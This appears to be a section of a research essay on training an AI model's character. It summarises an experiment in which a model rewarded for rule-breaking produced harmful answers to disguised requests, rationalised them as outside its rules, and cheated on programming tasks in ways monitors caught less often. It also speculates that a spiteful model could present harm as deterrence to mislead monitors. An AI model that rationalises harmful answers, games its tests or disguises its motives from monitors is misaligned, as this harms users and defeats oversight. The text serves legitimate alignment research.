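A developer also needs the character to survive later training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-20b a five-rule constitution that included avoiding harm, never cheating on an evaluation, and harmless preferences for certain cheeses. They taught the model this constitution through documents, example answers and reinforcement learning, then used more reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking the rules.

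In the first experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematical problems. After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%. The models with a trained character did so for 60%, but by 120 steps they had nearly caught up with the original. Rewarding them for following the constitution on some of the other prompts limited their rate of harmful answers to 65%. The delay was about the same when the constitution left out the rule against harm, so the rule probably did not cause it.

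The character did change how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a trained character first argued that their rules did not cover the request, for example because a homemade knife was only a small weapon. The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. In the second experiment, on programming tasks that allowed cheating, the trained character again failed to prevent it, and monitors caught a smaller share of the resulting hacks.

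This matters for spite because competitive training can reward a model for hurting its rivals. If the model's constitution allows punishment as a deterrent but forbids punishment for its own sake, a model that learns to hurt rivals anyway might describe every such act as deterrence. Its stated reasons would then be of little help to a monitor trying to tell deterrence from spite, which is already difficult.

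Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or none, and found little difference. This may not contradict the work on Claude, because the tests were different and the reasons in this experiment were unusual. One constitution, for example, derived the duty to avoid harm from America's interests. Explanations may help a model behave well in new situations but give it little protection against rewards for behaving badly. The researchers list other studies of later training, with conflicting results. Some kinds of alignment training persist, while others fade or disappear after a small amount of contrary data.

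### A character that wants to understand adversaries

None of these characters aimed to understand hostile people. A developer could write one that does, with statements such as "I want to know why people hurt each other, and I try to predict what they will really do." *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* recommends constitutions that describe who the model is, as these statements do.

Such a character seems most likely to help with portrayal, because the results of Jun and colleagues suggest that models play villains badly partly because they are unwilling to do it. The method of Maiya and colleagues could reduce this unwillingness. The preferred answers would be the larger model's faithful portrayals of villains, and the rejected answers would be the smaller model's softened versions. For this to work, the larger model would have to play villains well.

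These portrayals are risky because they are also malicious text in the assistant's own replies, the kind of data that changed models' traits in the Dark Triad study. Every example would need a clear request to play a part, and the training should include conversations in which the assistant finishes the part and returns to its own values. Experiments would be needed to find out whether that is enough.

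Prediction is harder to improve with a written character, because the model usually used as the teacher has the fault that the developer wants to remove. In distillation, the smaller model imitates forecasts by a post-trained model, which may already predict better behavior than people show. In reinforcement learning, a language model that judges the answers may score a hopeful forecast above an accurate one. A statement about accuracy in the constitution does not correct the teacher or the judge.

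Real outcomes could. Suppose people in a certain position retaliate 40% of the time. If the reward for a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, a forecast of q for retaliation earns on average

0.4 × ln(q) + 0.6 × ln(1 − q).

This is highest, at −0.67, when q is 0.4. A model that expects retaliation only 8% of the time scores −1.06. The rule therefore rewards the model for predicting the actual rate of hostility, regardless of how raters would like people to behave. Centaur's results already show that fine-tuning on human choices can improve prediction. The developer could train forecasts this way and use the constitution for the assistant's own conduct, so that the same model learns to expect revenge from people but avoid taking revenge itself.

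Reflections in pretraining could also include a sentence forecasting what a hostile person will do next. In the method of Minder and colleagues, the model that writes a reflection sees only the text before it. To write forecasts, it would also need to see the rest of the document, which shows what happened. If it guessed instead, and predicted retaliation 8% of the time when the true rate is 40%, keeping only the correct guesses would lower that share to about 5%. The reflections should still express the assistant's values, since neutral summaries lost most of the benefit of reflections.

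A character built around adversaries may have side effects. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, training for one trait also increased the models' preference for immediate rewards. An assistant with a strong interest in hostile people might see hostility in ordinary people too. It would then concede too readily in the bargaining problem and treat honest users as suspects. A test of such a character would need to include many harmless people who are blunt, angry or in a hurry.
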